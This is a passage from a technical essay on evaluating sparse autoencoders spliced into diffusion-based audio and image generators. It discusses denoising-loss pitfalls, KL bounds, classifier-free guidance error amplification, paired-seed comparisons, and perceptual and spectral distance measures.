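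Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 directions on six layers of each model and varied the number of active directions. In early layers, SAEs with few active directions lowered the loss. In two ordinary language models of similar size, the effect was much weaker or absent. (Their explained variance isn't quite comparable with the definition used so far, because they divide by the total squared length of the activations without subtracting the average first.)

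As the number of active directions rose, the reconstructions improved and the change in loss generally moved back toward zero. So the lower loss came from the SAE's errors, and choosing the SAE with the lowest spliced loss here would favor one that reconstructs the activations badly. Perhaps a very sparse reconstruction removes something in the early layers that makes the models' predictions worse, or moderates overconfident predictions. Either would be an interesting improvement in quality, but it wouldn't show that the SAE preserves the models' behavior.

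For cross-entropy, the reason this can happen is simple. If the true distribution of the missing token is q, the rise in loss is

KL(q ‖ spliced) − KL(q ‖ original)

and this is negative whenever the spliced model is closer to the truth. Since these models output probabilities at the masked positions, researchers could compute the KL divergence between the original and spliced predictions instead, as they do for ordinary text models. A diffusion model for sound or images outputs no probabilities, so the equivalent takes a little more work.

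### Noise that no model can predict

Many combinations of clip and noise could have produced the same z_t, so even an ideal network can't know which ε the researcher added. The best it can do under squared error is to predict the average of the possibilities, the conditional mean ε* = E[ε | z_t, c]. Write ε_o for the original model's prediction and ε_s for the spliced model's. The original model's loss splits into two parts:

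E‖ε_o − ε‖² = E‖ε_o − ε*‖² + E‖ε* − ε‖²

The second part is a lower bound on the loss of any network. Xu and colleagues show that it depends on the data and the noising process but not on the network, and that it is normally above zero and unknown. *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a similar residual loss for linear denoisers.

If the numbers in z₀ were independent and standard normal, and α_t² + σ_t² = 1, the floor would be α_t² per number. That is 0.5 when z_t is half signal and half noise by variance. If the original model is at this floor and the spliced model has a loss of 0.505, their loss curves will almost overlap and look comparable. But the 0.005 difference is the splice's entire effect on the loss, and the resulting change in the output can be large after the sampler has run the spliced model for dozens of steps.

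Subtracting the two losses removes the floor. What remains is

L_spliced − L_original = E‖ε_s − ε_o‖² + 2E[(ε_s − ε_o) · (ε_o − ε*)]

The first term on the right is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions, which is what a fidelity score should measure. If the original model predicts the conditional mean exactly, ε_o − ε* is zero, so the last term is also zero and the rise in loss equals the first term.

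If it doesn't, the last term can be positive or negative. Suppose the model predicts a single number, the best prediction is 0, and the original model predicts 0.1. A spliced model that predicts 0 differs from the original by 0.1 and lowers the loss by 0.01. A spliced model that predicts −0.1 differs from the original by twice as much but has exactly the same loss. In general, when the loss is unchanged, the squared difference between the two models can be up to four times the original model's excess loss over the floor, and the second spliced model reaches that limit.

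Real generators do sit above the floor. Xu and colleagues give ways to estimate it from the training data, which would also tell us how far the rise in loss could stray from the squared difference. They add that reaching the floor isn't the goal, since it may mean overfitting. (A network that reached it exactly on a finite training set would mostly reproduce the training clips.)

It is simpler to measure the squared difference itself at each noise level:

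D_t = E‖ε_s − ε_o‖²

Computing D_t takes the same two passes as the loss test. D_t is zero only if the two models make the same predictions on the test inputs, so an improvement can't cancel out damage elsewhere, as it can in the loss test. It is also less noisy, because the measured loss difference includes the product of the prediction change and the original model's error on that particular draw of ε, a term that averages out only over many draws. Because D_t doesn't involve the true noise, it also works on latents that the generator itself produces, for which there is no true noise.

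D_t needs a scale, and one option is to compute it again with the activations at the site replaced by their mean, then report one minus the ratio of the original value to the new one. This works like a recovered fraction measured from the mean, so the raw values should appear next to it.

Researchers could also use D_t as the SAE's training loss. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) notes that researchers have done the equivalent for text models, training SAEs to minimize the KL divergence between the model's original output and its output with the reconstruction. An SAE trained on D_t would use its directions for whatever affects the predicted noise and reconstruct the rest badly.

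### A bound on the difference between outputs

Latent diffusion has no exact counterpart to the sum of per-token KL divergences in text models, but some samplers allow an upper bound on the divergence between outputs.

These are the samplers that add fresh noise at every step. At step k, the sampler draws the next latent from a Gaussian distribution with mean

μ_k = a_k z_k − b_k ε̂

and standard deviation τ_k in every direction. Here ε̂ is the network's prediction, and the sampler's schedule fixes a_k, b_k and τ_k. Given the same latent z_k, the original and spliced models produce two Gaussians with the same variance and different means. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, so for this step it is

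‖μ_o − μ_s‖² / (2τ_k²) = b_k² ‖ε_o − ε_s‖² / (2τ_k²)

Now average each step's value over the latents that the original model passes through, and add up the steps. The total is exactly the divergence between the distributions of whole paths from pure noise to finished latent, because both models start from the same kind of noise. The finished latent is only the end of the path. Throwing away the rest can't increase the divergence, and neither can running the same decoder on both sets of latents. Therefore

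KL(original outputs ‖ spliced outputs) ≤ Σ_k E[ b_k² ‖ε_o − ε_s‖² / (2τ_k²) ]

For text, the sum equals the true divergence because the output includes every step of the path. A latent-diffusion generator discards its intermediate latents, so the true divergence may be much smaller than the sum. This bound follows from standard theory rather than from an SAE experiment.

To measure the denoising loss, an evaluator generates clips with the original model, also runs the spliced model on the current latent at every step, and records the squared difference between the two models' predictions. This takes only about twice as much compute as generation alone.

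The result can be large even when the denoising loss barely changes. Suppose a latent has 10,000 numbers, the sampler takes 50 steps, and b_k equals τ_k, so that each step contributes half the squared difference. If the splice changes each predicted number by 0.01, the squared difference is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. Each step then adds half a nat, for a total of 25 nats. If the original model predicts the conditional mean, the same splice would raise the denoising loss by only 0.0001 per number, which is too small to notice on a plot.

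A divergence of 25 nats guarantees almost nothing about how similar the two models' clips are. At 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the frequency of any property of the clips, such as being in a minor key, differs by at most 10 percentage points between the models. Even a divergence well below 25 nats is compatible with mostly bad output, a point Theis, van den Oord and Bethge made about likelihoods in 2015. If a spliced model behaved like the original for 1% of its clips and produced hiss for the other 99%, its probability for any good clip would be at least a hundredth of the original's, so its divergence from the original would be at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. To bring the invented splice down from 25 nats to 0.02, its errors would have to be about 35 times smaller.

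Errors in the latent can also increase D_t and the bound without changing the sound, if they lie in a direction that the decoder ignores. A large bound is therefore only weak evidence against distribution-level fidelity, although a small one is good evidence for it.

The derivation also requires noise at every step. Some samplers add none at the last step, so the bound covers only the latent just before that step. Others use a variance predicted by the network, which adds terms to the formula.

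Deterministic samplers add no noise after the start, so each model maps a given z_k to a single next latent. The KL divergence between two different points is infinite, however close they are, and the formula accordingly goes to infinity as τ_k goes to zero. The argument then provides no bound, even if the outputs are similar. A bound for a noisy sampler doesn't carry over either. Xu and colleagues describe a random and a deterministic process that produce the same distribution, but this holds only when the predictions are exact, and a spliced model's won't be. The missing bound matters in practice because deterministic sampling is common. The Euler sampler that Lei and Yao used and the DDIM sampler in Yeung and colleagues' prompt-switching test are both normally deterministic.

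### Averaging over noise levels

A single figure for the denoising loss is an average over noise levels, and the choice of weights can decide which SAE looks better. Researchers make part of this choice without noticing when they pick a prediction target. Converting a prediction of the noise into a prediction of the clean latent multiplies the squared difference by σ_t²/α_t². That factor is about 0.01 when noise makes up 1% of the variance in z_t, and 99 when it makes up 99%. Here are two invented SAEs, with squared differences per number:

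| | Low noise (1%) | High noise (99%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A, predicted noise | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0055 |
| SAE B, predicted noise | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0030 |
| SAE A, predicted clean latent | 0.0001 | 0.099 | 0.050 |
| SAE B, predicted clean latent | 0.00001 | 0.495 | 0.248 |

SAE B looks nearly twice as good as SAE A when scored on noise, but SAE A looks five times as good as SAE B when scored on the clean latent. Both halves of the table use the same SAEs and generator.

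Differences at high noise also have different consequences from differences at low noise, because a generator settles the overall layout early and refines details later. Yeung and colleagues switched prompts during image generation and measured how much the edited part of the picture changed, using a perceptual distance called LPIPS. When the switch came at step 9 of 50, the top tenth of cases had distances of at least 0.63. For switches at steps 19, 29 and 39, the corresponding figures were 0.40, 0.15 and 0.04. These results come from prompt changes in images rather than SAE errors in audio, but a splice that damages the early steps will probably change the content of a clip more than one that does equal damage near the end.

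It is therefore best to report D_t as a curve against noise level. If a paper needs one number, it can combine the D_t values using the weights b_k²/(2τ_k²) from the bound. For a stochastic sampler, these weights are tied to how the sampler uses each prediction, but they don't reflect what listeners notice.

### Real clips and the generator's own clips

The standard denoising test, like next-token loss on real recordings, never runs the network on its own earlier output. During generation, the network can receive latents that differ from anything in the test set.

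The model that makes hiss 99% of the time shows how much a test on noised recordings can miss. When a real clip has moderate noise, z_t still contains enough signal to identify it as music, so the best prediction under this model is almost the same as the original's. The two models' predictions differ only at the highest noise levels, where z_t could have come from any kind of clip. The test would show a near-perfect splice with a small problem at one end of the curve. But generation starts at that end, and most clips are already hiss by the time the noise has cleared.

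Measuring D_t during generation is better, but the result depends on which model generates. Following the original model's path gives the bound above, which stays low if the spliced model can still make everything the original makes, even if it also makes many bad clips. If the spliced model generates instead, and the original model is run on its latents at each step, the same argument shows that the sum bounds the divergence in the other direction, KL(spliced outputs ‖ original outputs). This divergence is very large if the spliced model often produces clips that the original almost never would. The hiss would therefore make the sum large, because the sum can't be smaller than the divergence it bounds. Measuring both directions requires two sets of generations.

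The algorithm in *TIDE* collects the SAE's training activations from noised real images, whereas Yeung and colleagues and Lei and Yao collected theirs while the models generated. An SAE trained on activations from noised recordings may reconstruct activations less well during generation, and a loss test on more noised recordings won't reveal this.

DLM-Scope is one of the few studies that tested spliced-in SAEs on a model's own output. Wang and colleagues inserted the SAEs while the instruction-tuned version of Dream generated 30-token answers in 30 steps, then measured the loss on those answers. In shallow and middle layers, SAEs trained on the untuned model worked about as well as SAEs trained on the tuned one. In the deepest layer tested, the SAE from the untuned model raised the loss much more than the SAE from the tuned model.

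### Guidance multiplies the error

Most text-to-image and text-to-audio generators don't use the network's prediction as it comes. At each step they run the network once with the prompt and once without it, and push the result away from the version without the prompt. This is classifier-free guidance. With ε_c for the prediction with the prompt, ε_u for the one without, and w for the guidance weight, the sampler uses

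ε_guided = ε_u + w(ε_c − ε_u) = w ε_c − (w − 1) ε_u

Yeung and colleagues generated their training images with w = 7.5. Some software defines w as one less than this formula does, so a setting of 6 there equals 7 here. The denoising loss normally evaluates one prediction at a time, without guidance, so it doesn't measure how the formula changes the SAE's errors.

At a guidance scale of w = 7, a splice that shifts the prediction with the prompt by e_c and the prediction without it by e_u shifts the guided prediction by 7e_c − 6e_u. If the two errors are independent and equal in size, the guided error is √(49 + 36) = √85, or about 9.2, times as large as either. If they are identical, the guided error equals either one, so guidance does not amplify it.

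| Errors with and without the prompt (w = 7) | Size of the guided error |
|---|---|
| Identical | 1 × |
| Correlation 0.9 | 3.1 × |
| Independent | 9.2 × |
| Equal and opposite | 13 × |
| Error only in the prediction with the prompt | 7 × |

Both passes start from the same noisy latent, so their errors are probably correlated. But even at a correlation of 0.9, combining the passes triples the error. The part that doesn't cancel is the part that depends on the prompt. Suppose an SAE has no direction for "banjo". Given the prompt "banjo solo", the reconstruction loses the banjo in the pass with the prompt, while the pass without the prompt may have contained little banjo in the first place. This is close to the case in the last row of the table, where the full error is multiplied by seven.

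Squared measures grow even faster. If the errors are independent, D_t and the bound increase by a factor of 85, which would raise the 25 nats in the earlier example to about 2,100. The bound remains valid under guidance as long as its squared difference is computed between the guided predictions.

Researchers should therefore state where they inserted the SAE. Yeung and colleagues collected activations only from the pass with the prompt, and steered only that pass. Splicing such an SAE into both passes would give it a kind of activation absent from its training data, and splicing it into one pass would rule out any cancellation. It is safest to test the generator as people use it, with the same passes and guidance weight, and to compute D_t on the guided prediction.

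## Comparing outputs made from the same prompt and random seed

The most direct way to test a splice is to generate one clip with the original model and another with the spliced model, then compare them. Both runs use the same prompt, starting noise and sampler settings, so any difference between the clips comes from the splice. Unlike the denoising loss, this comparison includes the effects of guidance, the decoder and errors that build up during generation. It also works with deterministic samplers, for which the bound on the KL divergence is infinite.

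If the two clips match for many prompts and seeds, that is strong evidence of sample-level fidelity. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a small error early in generation can lead to a different clip that is just as good.

### Giving both models the same random numbers

Two runs with the same seed get the same noise only if they use the resulting sequence of random numbers in the same way. It is safer to save the numbers themselves and reuse them in both runs. For latent diffusion, these are the grid of starting noise and, if the sampler adds fresh noise at later steps, one more grid for each of those steps.

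Two quick checks can catch mistakes in the setup. The first is to run the original model twice with the saved numbers. The distance between the two outputs should be zero, or very nearly zero on hardware that introduces small rounding differences. The second is to leave the splicing code in place but have it return the original activation, which should also give a distance of zero.

Generators that write codec tokens have no starting noise, but the Gumbel-max method gives them an equivalent. For each token i in the vocabulary, draw a number u_i uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

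g_i = −log(−log u_i)

The sampler then chooses the token with the largest value of log p_i + g_i, where p_i is the probability the model gives to token i. This picks each token with probability exactly p_i. Since the g_i don't depend on the model, researchers can save one set for each position and codebook and reuse it for both models. If the two models give the same probabilities, they produce the same tokens.

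If the two models' token probabilities differ only a little, the models usually still choose the same token when they use the same random numbers. Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the spliced model gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The models then choose different tokens 20% of the time. No other way of sharing random numbers could make them differ less often, because each token's probability has changed by 20 percentage points.

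Even so, exact matches rarely last long. If the spliced model's probabilities are 0.57 and 0.43, the KL divergence is only 0.01 nats, but the sampled tokens differ 7% of the time. If that rate held for every token, the first difference would come after about 14 tokens on average. MusicGen generates 200 tokens per second of audio, so its two clips would diverge in less than a tenth of a second. At a disagreement rate of 0.1%, they would match for about five seconds on average, and only one 30-second clip in 400 would match completely.

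After the first token that differs, the two models continue different sequences. The changed token may be one of the many near-duplicates that decode to almost the same sound, and the music can then carry on as before. But it may also start a different note, which can change the melody, the harmony and when the drums next come in. The shared random numbers make the sequences more likely to rejoin, especially if the model's predictions depend mostly on the last few frames, but they don't guarantee it.

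Researchers can therefore learn more by running the comparison in two ways. First, they let each model continue from its own tokens and compare the decoded sound. Second, they give both models the original model's tokens at every position and count how often the same random numbers lead to the same choice. Because an early mismatch can't affect later predictions in the second test, the count shows whether a large difference in sound comes from many bad predictions or from a few early ones. A system like CosyVoice3 also needs the same starting noise in its later acoustic stage, or the two clips will differ even when all their speech tokens agree.

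### How a small error becomes a different clip

In latent diffusion, the differences are continuous, but they can grow in a similar way. Let δ_k be the difference between the spliced and original runs' latents just before step k. As before, a sampler step computes a_k z_k − b_k ε̂ and may then add noise. After the step, the difference is approximately

δ_{k−1} ≈ J_k δ_k − b_k (ε_s − ε_o)

Here J_k is a matrix that describes how the original model's step responds to a small change in its input, and ε_s − ε_o is the new error that the splice makes on the current latent. Any fresh noise cancels because both runs receive the same noise. Each step's error is then multiplied by the matrices of all later steps. An error from the first of 50 steps ends up about 11 times as large if each later step enlarges it by 5%, and shrinks to about 8% of its original size if each later step reduces it by 5%.

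In the same model, a small error can vanish for one seed and grow for another. Suppose a generator can make only two clips, represented by +1 and −1, with equal probability. With a deterministic sampler and perfect predictions, starting noise above zero leads to +1 and starting noise below zero leads to −1. If a splice lowers the latent by 0.02 at the start, a seed that began at 1.5 still ends at +1, and the error vanishes. A seed that began at 0.01 now ends at −1 instead of +1, so the error grows from 0.02 to 2, even though both clips are good outputs.

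About 0.8% of seeds lie close enough to zero for this splice to change their output, so the proportion of +1 clips falls only from 50% to 49.2%. But a real clip involves many choices, such as the instrument, the key and where the drums come in. If there were 100 independent choices like this one, the splice would change at least one of them in 55% of clips. Comparing clips seed by seed would reveal these changes, but comparing the two sets as a whole would show almost no difference, because the frequency of each option would barely change.

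Experiments on image generators support the idea that early changes matter most for content. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and added the SAEs' directions to the model's activations at different stages of generation. Early edits could move an object into a chosen quarter of the picture. Edits in the middle stage changed the style but not the layout, and edits near the end changed only fine texture.

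Tinaz and colleagues found a direction that was active in cartoon-like images. Adding it in the middle stage of generation made the picture more like a cartoon. Adding it early changed the composition but didn't reliably make the picture cartoonish at any strength they tried. An early error in a "style" direction can therefore change what is in the picture, so a direction's label is a poor guide to the damage the splice will do if the SAE reconstructs that direction badly. However, these changes were deliberate, and reconstruction errors may be smaller and less consistent.

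### LPIPS and LPAPS

Subtracting one image from another pixel by pixel is a crude way to compare them, since a slight shift of a striped shirt can change thousands of pixels without changing what anyone would say about the picture. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the activations of a pretrained image network instead. The calculation goes like this:

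1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, scale the activation vector to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's vectors from the other's.
4. Multiply each channel by a learned weight, square the results and add them up.
5. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

The weights come from human judgments of which of two distorted image patches looked closer to an original. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a larger perceptual difference.

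LPAPS is the audio counterpart. It uses the activations of a pretrained audio network, which normally receives a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and time. Researchers have used different networks, so LPAPS values from different implementations aren't comparable.

Both measures compare activations at matching positions. In audio, these positions are moments in time and often frequency bands, so LPAPS may give a large distance between two performances of the same tune if one starts half a second later. That is reasonable for sample-level fidelity, which requires the same clip, but it makes the distance a poor guide to whether the output is worse for a listener. Spectral distances, which don't use a pretrained network, are also sensitive to timing. LPAPS may also respond weakly to a wrong note that any musician would notice, if its network learned mainly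 to recognize types of sound.

### A splice in SDXL Turbo

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of paired test on SDXL Turbo, an image generator that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its network has 11 transformer blocks that bring in information from the prompt. Surkov and colleagues removed each block's contribution in turn, looked at the resulting images, and picked the four blocks that seemed to matter most.

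They trained the SAEs on the update that each block adds to its input, using one-step generations for 1.5 million prompts. Each generation gives a 16 × 16 grid of update vectors per block, for a total of 384 million vectors per block. They then generated images in one step from 100 random prompts, replacing one block's update with its SAE reconstruction, and compared each image with the one made without the replacement.

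The table gives their results for SAEs with 5,120 directions. The pixel distance adds up the absolute differences in red, green and blue, so its maximum is 765.

| Block | Explained variance, 10 active directions | Pixel distance, 10 active | LPIPS, 10 active | Explained variance, 20 active | LPIPS, 20 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 73.7% | 65.0 | 0.258 | 78.8% | 0.219 |
| mid.0 | 58.8% | 44.0 | 0.163 | 66.5% | 0.133 |
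| up.0.0 | 64.2% | 42.1 | 0.162 | 70.6% | 0.130 |
| up.0.1 | 67.1% | 39.8 | 0.145 | 74.2% | 0.110 |

The block down.2.1 has the highest explained variance but also the largest LPIPS distance in all six settings that Surkov and colleagues tested, which combine 5, 10 or 20 active directions with a dictionary of 640 or 5,120. They found that this block strongly influences the image's composition, including the size and orientation of objects. That would explain why a fairly small error in its update changes the image so much.

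Even within one block, the SAE that explains more variance doesn't always preserve the image better. For up.0.1, an SAE with 640 directions and 20 active explained 66.7% of the variance and had an LPIPS of 0.120. One with 5,120 directions and 10 active explained slightly more, 67.1%, but had a worse LPIPS of 0.145. In down.2.1 and up.0.0 too, allowing twice as many active directions preserved the image better than making the dictionary eight times as large, although the larger dictionary explained more variance.

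Surkov and colleagues describe the changes as minor and the LPIPS scores as fairly low, but the pixel differences are large enough to warrant some caution. With 10 active directions in down.2.1, pixels changed by an average of 65, or about 22 levels out of 255 in each color. The median change was only 35, so some parts of the image must have changed much more than others. In another experiment on the same block, they made a strong deliberate edit by adding five times a feature's existing activation, which changed pixels by 79 to 101 on average, depending on the part of the image. The comparison is rough because that experiment used images in which the feature was already active, but the reconstruction error is not far below the change from an intentional edit.

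Perhaps for this reason, they didn't use the splice in the rest of their work. To keep reconstruction errors out of their results, they added learned directions to the original updates or subtracted them. As in other steering experiments, this leaves in place whatever the SAEs failed to explain. Their main results use SAEs with 160 active directions, which explain more of the variance than the sparser ones, but they report splice results only for SAEs with up to 20.

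### What one step leaves out

In one-step generation, no later step receives the result of the splice as input, so errors cannot build up or fade. The one-step distance can therefore be larger or smaller than the multi-step distance.

Surkov and colleagues checked how well the SAEs reconstruct updates in longer generations. Explained variance stayed high through SDXL Turbo's four-step process and a 20-step generation by the original SDXL, although the SAEs were trained only on one-step activations. This removes one reason to expect failure, but it doesn't measure how reconstruction errors combine across steps.

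*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence about the effect of more steps. The researchers used the same SAEs to steer SANA-Sprint, a one-step image generator, and its teacher model, SANA. They kept the prompt, starting noise and sampler settings fixed, changed one object, and measured LPIPS in the rest of the picture. Average LPIPS was 0.15 to 0.18 in the one-step model and 0.21 to 0.25 in its teacher. More steps may explain the larger side effects, but the two models differ in other ways, and the researchers chose the steering strength separately for each case.

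SDXL Turbo also runs without classifier-free guidance by default, so its splice test doesn't measure how guidance affects the error. In SDXL, which does use guidance, Surkov and colleagues added a "tiger texture" direction to the passes with and without the prompt, and no tiger texture appeared. The texture did appear when they added the direction at half the strength to the prompted pass alone. This fits the guidance formula, which doesn't amplify a change that is identical in both passes.

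Splicing only a block's update also limits the comparison, because the block's input stays intact. Suppose the update's variance is 20% of the output's. An SAE that explains 70% of the update's variance then leaves only 6% of the output's variance unexplained. An SAE with the same score on the whole output would leave 30% unexplained, so splicing it in would probably do more damage. SDXL Turbo also has skip connections, which carry activations from early parts of the network directly to later parts, bypassing the spliced block. Tinaz and colleagues suspected that similar connections in Stable Diffusion weakened their edits, and they needed large steering strengths to overcome this.

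A small distance may therefore mean that the SAE did well or that the block didn't matter much. For example, the SAEs for mid.0 have the lowest explained variance in every setting, but their LPIPS scores are similar to those for up.0.0. Surkov and colleagues also found that removing mid.0's update had only a subtle effect on the image. To separate the two explanations, one can measure LPIPS with the update removed and report the splice's distance as a fraction of that, just as the recovered fraction normalizes loss.

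### Why there are so few spliced images

Many later studies of SAEs in image generators have also preferred to add directions to the original activations. Tinaz and colleagues considered decoding an edited sparse code but rejected it because the SAE can't reconstruct its input perfectly. Neither their main text nor that of *D-Scope* reports spliced images, although *D-Scope* trained 150 SAEs and already used the paired design and LPIPS.

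In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1, a much larger image generator with 12 billion parameters. They scored the SAEs by reconstruction and by how easily a vision-language model could describe the features, but they don't report spliced images. Most of the variance in FLUX.1's activations lies in a few dozen directions. When they trained SAEs on the raw activations, more than 99% of the features were dead, meaning they almost never activated, but the SAEs could still explain over 60% of the variance. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had equal variance brought the share of dead features below 30%.

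One of the paper's reconstruction scores, called variance explained, is based on squared correlations. A reconstruction that was exact except that every value was halved would still get a perfect score, but the generator's later layers might produce much worse output from it. Splicing the reconstruction into the generator and comparing the outputs would reveal any such damage.

Their steering results are another reason to test the full generation. They trained most of the SAEs on single-step generations, then added steering directions during the first five of seven steps. Adding them at every step produced visible artifacts. A steering direction shifts the activations the same way each time, so its effect may build up faster than reconstruction errors, which vary with the input. But a spliced-in SAE also runs at every step, and a one-step test can't show whether it causes artifacts too.

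In *TIDE*, Huang and colleagues spliced their SAEs into full generations but scored the images without pairing them by seed. The 100-prompt test in SDXL Turbo therefore remains unusual, and it provides no direct evidence about sound.

### Comparing the distance with that between two seeds

An LPIPS of 0.26 or an LPAPS of 4 means little without something to compare it with. The natural comparison is the distance between two clips that the original model makes from the same prompt with different seeds. Write G_o(c, s) for the original model's clip from prompt c and seed s, G_s(c, s) for the spliced model's clip, and d for the distance. Then compute

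r = E[d(G_o(c, s), G_s(c, s))] / E[d(G_o(c, s), G_o(c, s′))]

where s′ is a different seed and E averages over seeds. If r is 0, the splice left every clip unchanged as far as the distance can tell. If r is about 1, the spliced clip is as far from the original as an unrelated attempt at the same prompt, so the splice has effectively drawn a new seed.

The ratio should be computed separately for each prompt, because outputs vary more between seeds for some prompts than for others. Outputs from two seeds might be 0.60 apart for "orchestral film music" but only 0.15 apart for "a steady electronic tone". If a splice moves each output by 0.12, it has kept most of what the seed determined in the orchestral clip (r = 0.2) but little of it in the tone (r = 0.8).

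Averaging over seeds can also hide how the changes are distributed across clips. For the orchestral prompt, an r of 0.2 could mean that every clip changed slightly, or that four out of five clips stayed exactly the same and the fifth became a different piece. The two-clip generator above behaves in the second way. A histogram of the paired distances would distinguish these cases.

When r is close to 1, the paired distance alone can't show whether the spliced clips are good. It also helps to measure the distance between spliced and original clips made with different seeds, d(G_s(c, s), G_o(c, s′)). If the spliced clips are ordinary outputs for the prompt, this distance should be about the same as the distance between two original clips made with different seeds. Hiss would probably be further from the original clips, and a clip with little detail might be closer to all of them. A clear difference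 in either direction is a warning, but similar distances don't prove that the two sets match.

Surkov and colleagues don't give the two-seed distance for SDXL Turbo, so their LPIPS scores are hard to judge. *D-Scope* provides the closest comparison, using images made from the same starting noise but with a changed prompt, such as a request for a different color or material. Outside the object being changed, the average LPIPS was 0.29 to 0.42 across the three generators tested. The splice in down.2.1 scored 0.26, not far below this range. The models and measured regions differ, but the comparison makes it hard to call the splice's effect minor without more evidence.

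### The changed-prompt limit in TADA

*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) also uses the effect of changing the prompt as a reference for comparison. The study steered ACE-Step, a text-to-music generator, towards or away from nine concepts, such as a faster tempo or a female voice. It first found that two of the model's 24 cross-attention layers, where information from the prompt enters, had most of the influence over such concepts. One of its methods trains an SAE on those layers and adds the sum of the directions associated with a concept to the layers' original outputs, rather than splicing in the SAE's reconstruction.

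Staniszewski and colleagues generated 100 thirty-second tracks at each of 30 steering strengths and measured the LPAPS distance from the unsteered track. Their preservation score is

p(α) = LPAPS(α_max) − LPAPS(α)

where α is the steering strength. They set α_max separately for each method, at the point where the distance equals that between tracks made from two different prompts. Without this limit, a method could look effective at adding a piano simply because it had replaced the whole track with piano music. Within the limit, SAE steering gave the best trade-off between preserving the track and changing the concept, as judged by two audio-text models.

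The same limit would be useful in a splice test, but it should not be the pass mark, because a splice, unlike steering, is supposed to leave the track unchanged. A splice that changed a track as much as a new prompt does would have failed to reproduce the original, even if the result sounded fine.

The two reference distances also detect different losses. Cross-attention layers bring the prompt into the model, so an SAE there might lose "female voice" while the starting noise still fixes the rhythm and structure. The paired distance could then be well below the two-seed distance even though the splice removed something the user asked for. Comparing the paired distance with the distance caused by deleting "female voice" from the prompt, at the same seed, would show whether the splice changed the track about as much as deleting those words would. Staniszewski and colleagues already have the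 SAE, the unsteered tracks and the LPAPS code, so the main thing missing for ACE-Step is a set of tracks generated with the SAE's reconstruction in place.

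## Spectral and waveform distances

Measures older than LPIPS and LPAPS compare sounds directly, as waveforms or spectrograms. They take little compute, and engineers have long used them to test audio compressors, where the decoded sound should match the recording moment by moment. They suit a splice test only if the spliced clip should match the original that closely, which depends on whether the generator still has to sample after the splice.

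### From waveform to spectrogram

Let s be the waveform of the original clip and ŝ the waveform of the spliced one. The signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), in decibels, compares the energy of the original with the energy of the difference:

SDR = 10 log₁₀( ‖s‖² / ‖s − ŝ‖² )

At 20 dB, the difference has 1% of the original's energy. Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018), in *SDR*, recommended a scale-invariant version, SI-SDR, which first multiplies the original by whatever constant fits best:

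SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀( ‖αs‖² / ‖αs − ŝ‖² ), with α = (ŝ · s) / ‖s‖²

SI-SDR ignores a constant change in volume, which is convenient for separating voices. But a spliced model that plays everything at half volume has changed its behavior, so a splice test should also report α. Plain SDR can mislead too, because if a clip contains noise with as much energy as the music, halving the volume of the whole clip raises the score by 3 dB. Older papers may also use "SDR" for a third formula, from a popular toolkit, that filters the original to fit the output before comparing them. When Le Roux and colleagues removed most of the frequencies from a speech recording, it still scored 11.6 dB with the toolkit, but −4.7 dB with SI-SDR.

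Spectral distances start from the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and measures the frequencies in each:

X(m, k) = Σ_n x(n) w(n − mH) e^(−2πikn/N)

Here x(n) is the nth sample, w is a window that fades each frame in and out, H is the spacing between frames, and N is the frame length. Each X(m, k) is a complex number whose magnitude is the strength of frequency k in frame m and whose phase is the position within the cycle. A spectrogram S keeps only the magnitudes.

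A longer frame gives finer frequency resolution but coarser time resolution. At 44,100 samples per second, a frame of 2,048 samples lasts 46 milliseconds and separates frequencies about 22 Hz apart. A frame of 64 samples lasts 1.5 milliseconds, but its frequencies are 689 Hz apart.

The log-mel distance pools the frequencies into bands that get wider towards the top of the range, roughly as human hearing does. With M and M̂ for the two pooled spectrograms, it is

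D_mel = mean | log M − log M̂ |

The multi-resolution STFT distance skips the pooling and uses several frame lengths. *ETTA* (2024) gives this version, which is part of the training loss for Stable Audio Open's compressor:

D_MR = Σ_i ( ‖S_i − Ŝ_i‖_F / ‖S_i‖_F + (1/T) ‖log S_i − log Ŝ_i‖₁ )

The sum runs over frame lengths, and T is the number of frames. ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squares, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The first term depends mostly on the loudest parts of the sound. The second term weights a doubling in a quiet part the same as a doubling in a loud part.

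| Measure | What it ignores |
|---|---|
| SDR | Nothing, since any change to the waveform counts |
| SI-SDR | Constant changes in volume, and turning the waveform upside down |
| Log-mel distance | Phase, and differences between frequencies in the same band |
| Multi-resolution STFT distance | Phase |

The last two distances have many variants, with different frame lengths, logarithms and weights, so values from different papers can't be compared unless the settings match.

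### A quarter of a millisecond

Take a steady 1,000 Hz tone and delay it by a quarter of a millisecond. Nobody would hear the difference, but the delay is exactly a quarter of a cycle, so the two waveforms are uncorrelated and the SI-SDR is minus infinity. For a pure tone of frequency f and a delay τ, the formula works out to

SI-SDR = 20 log₁₀ | cot(2πfτ) |

A delay of a tenth of a millisecond gives a score of 2.8 dB. A delay of half a millisecond inverts the tone but gives it a perfect, infinite score, because α can be negative. The score is most sensitive to delay at high frequencies. Delaying a 5,000 Hz tone by one sample lowers its score to 1.3 dB.

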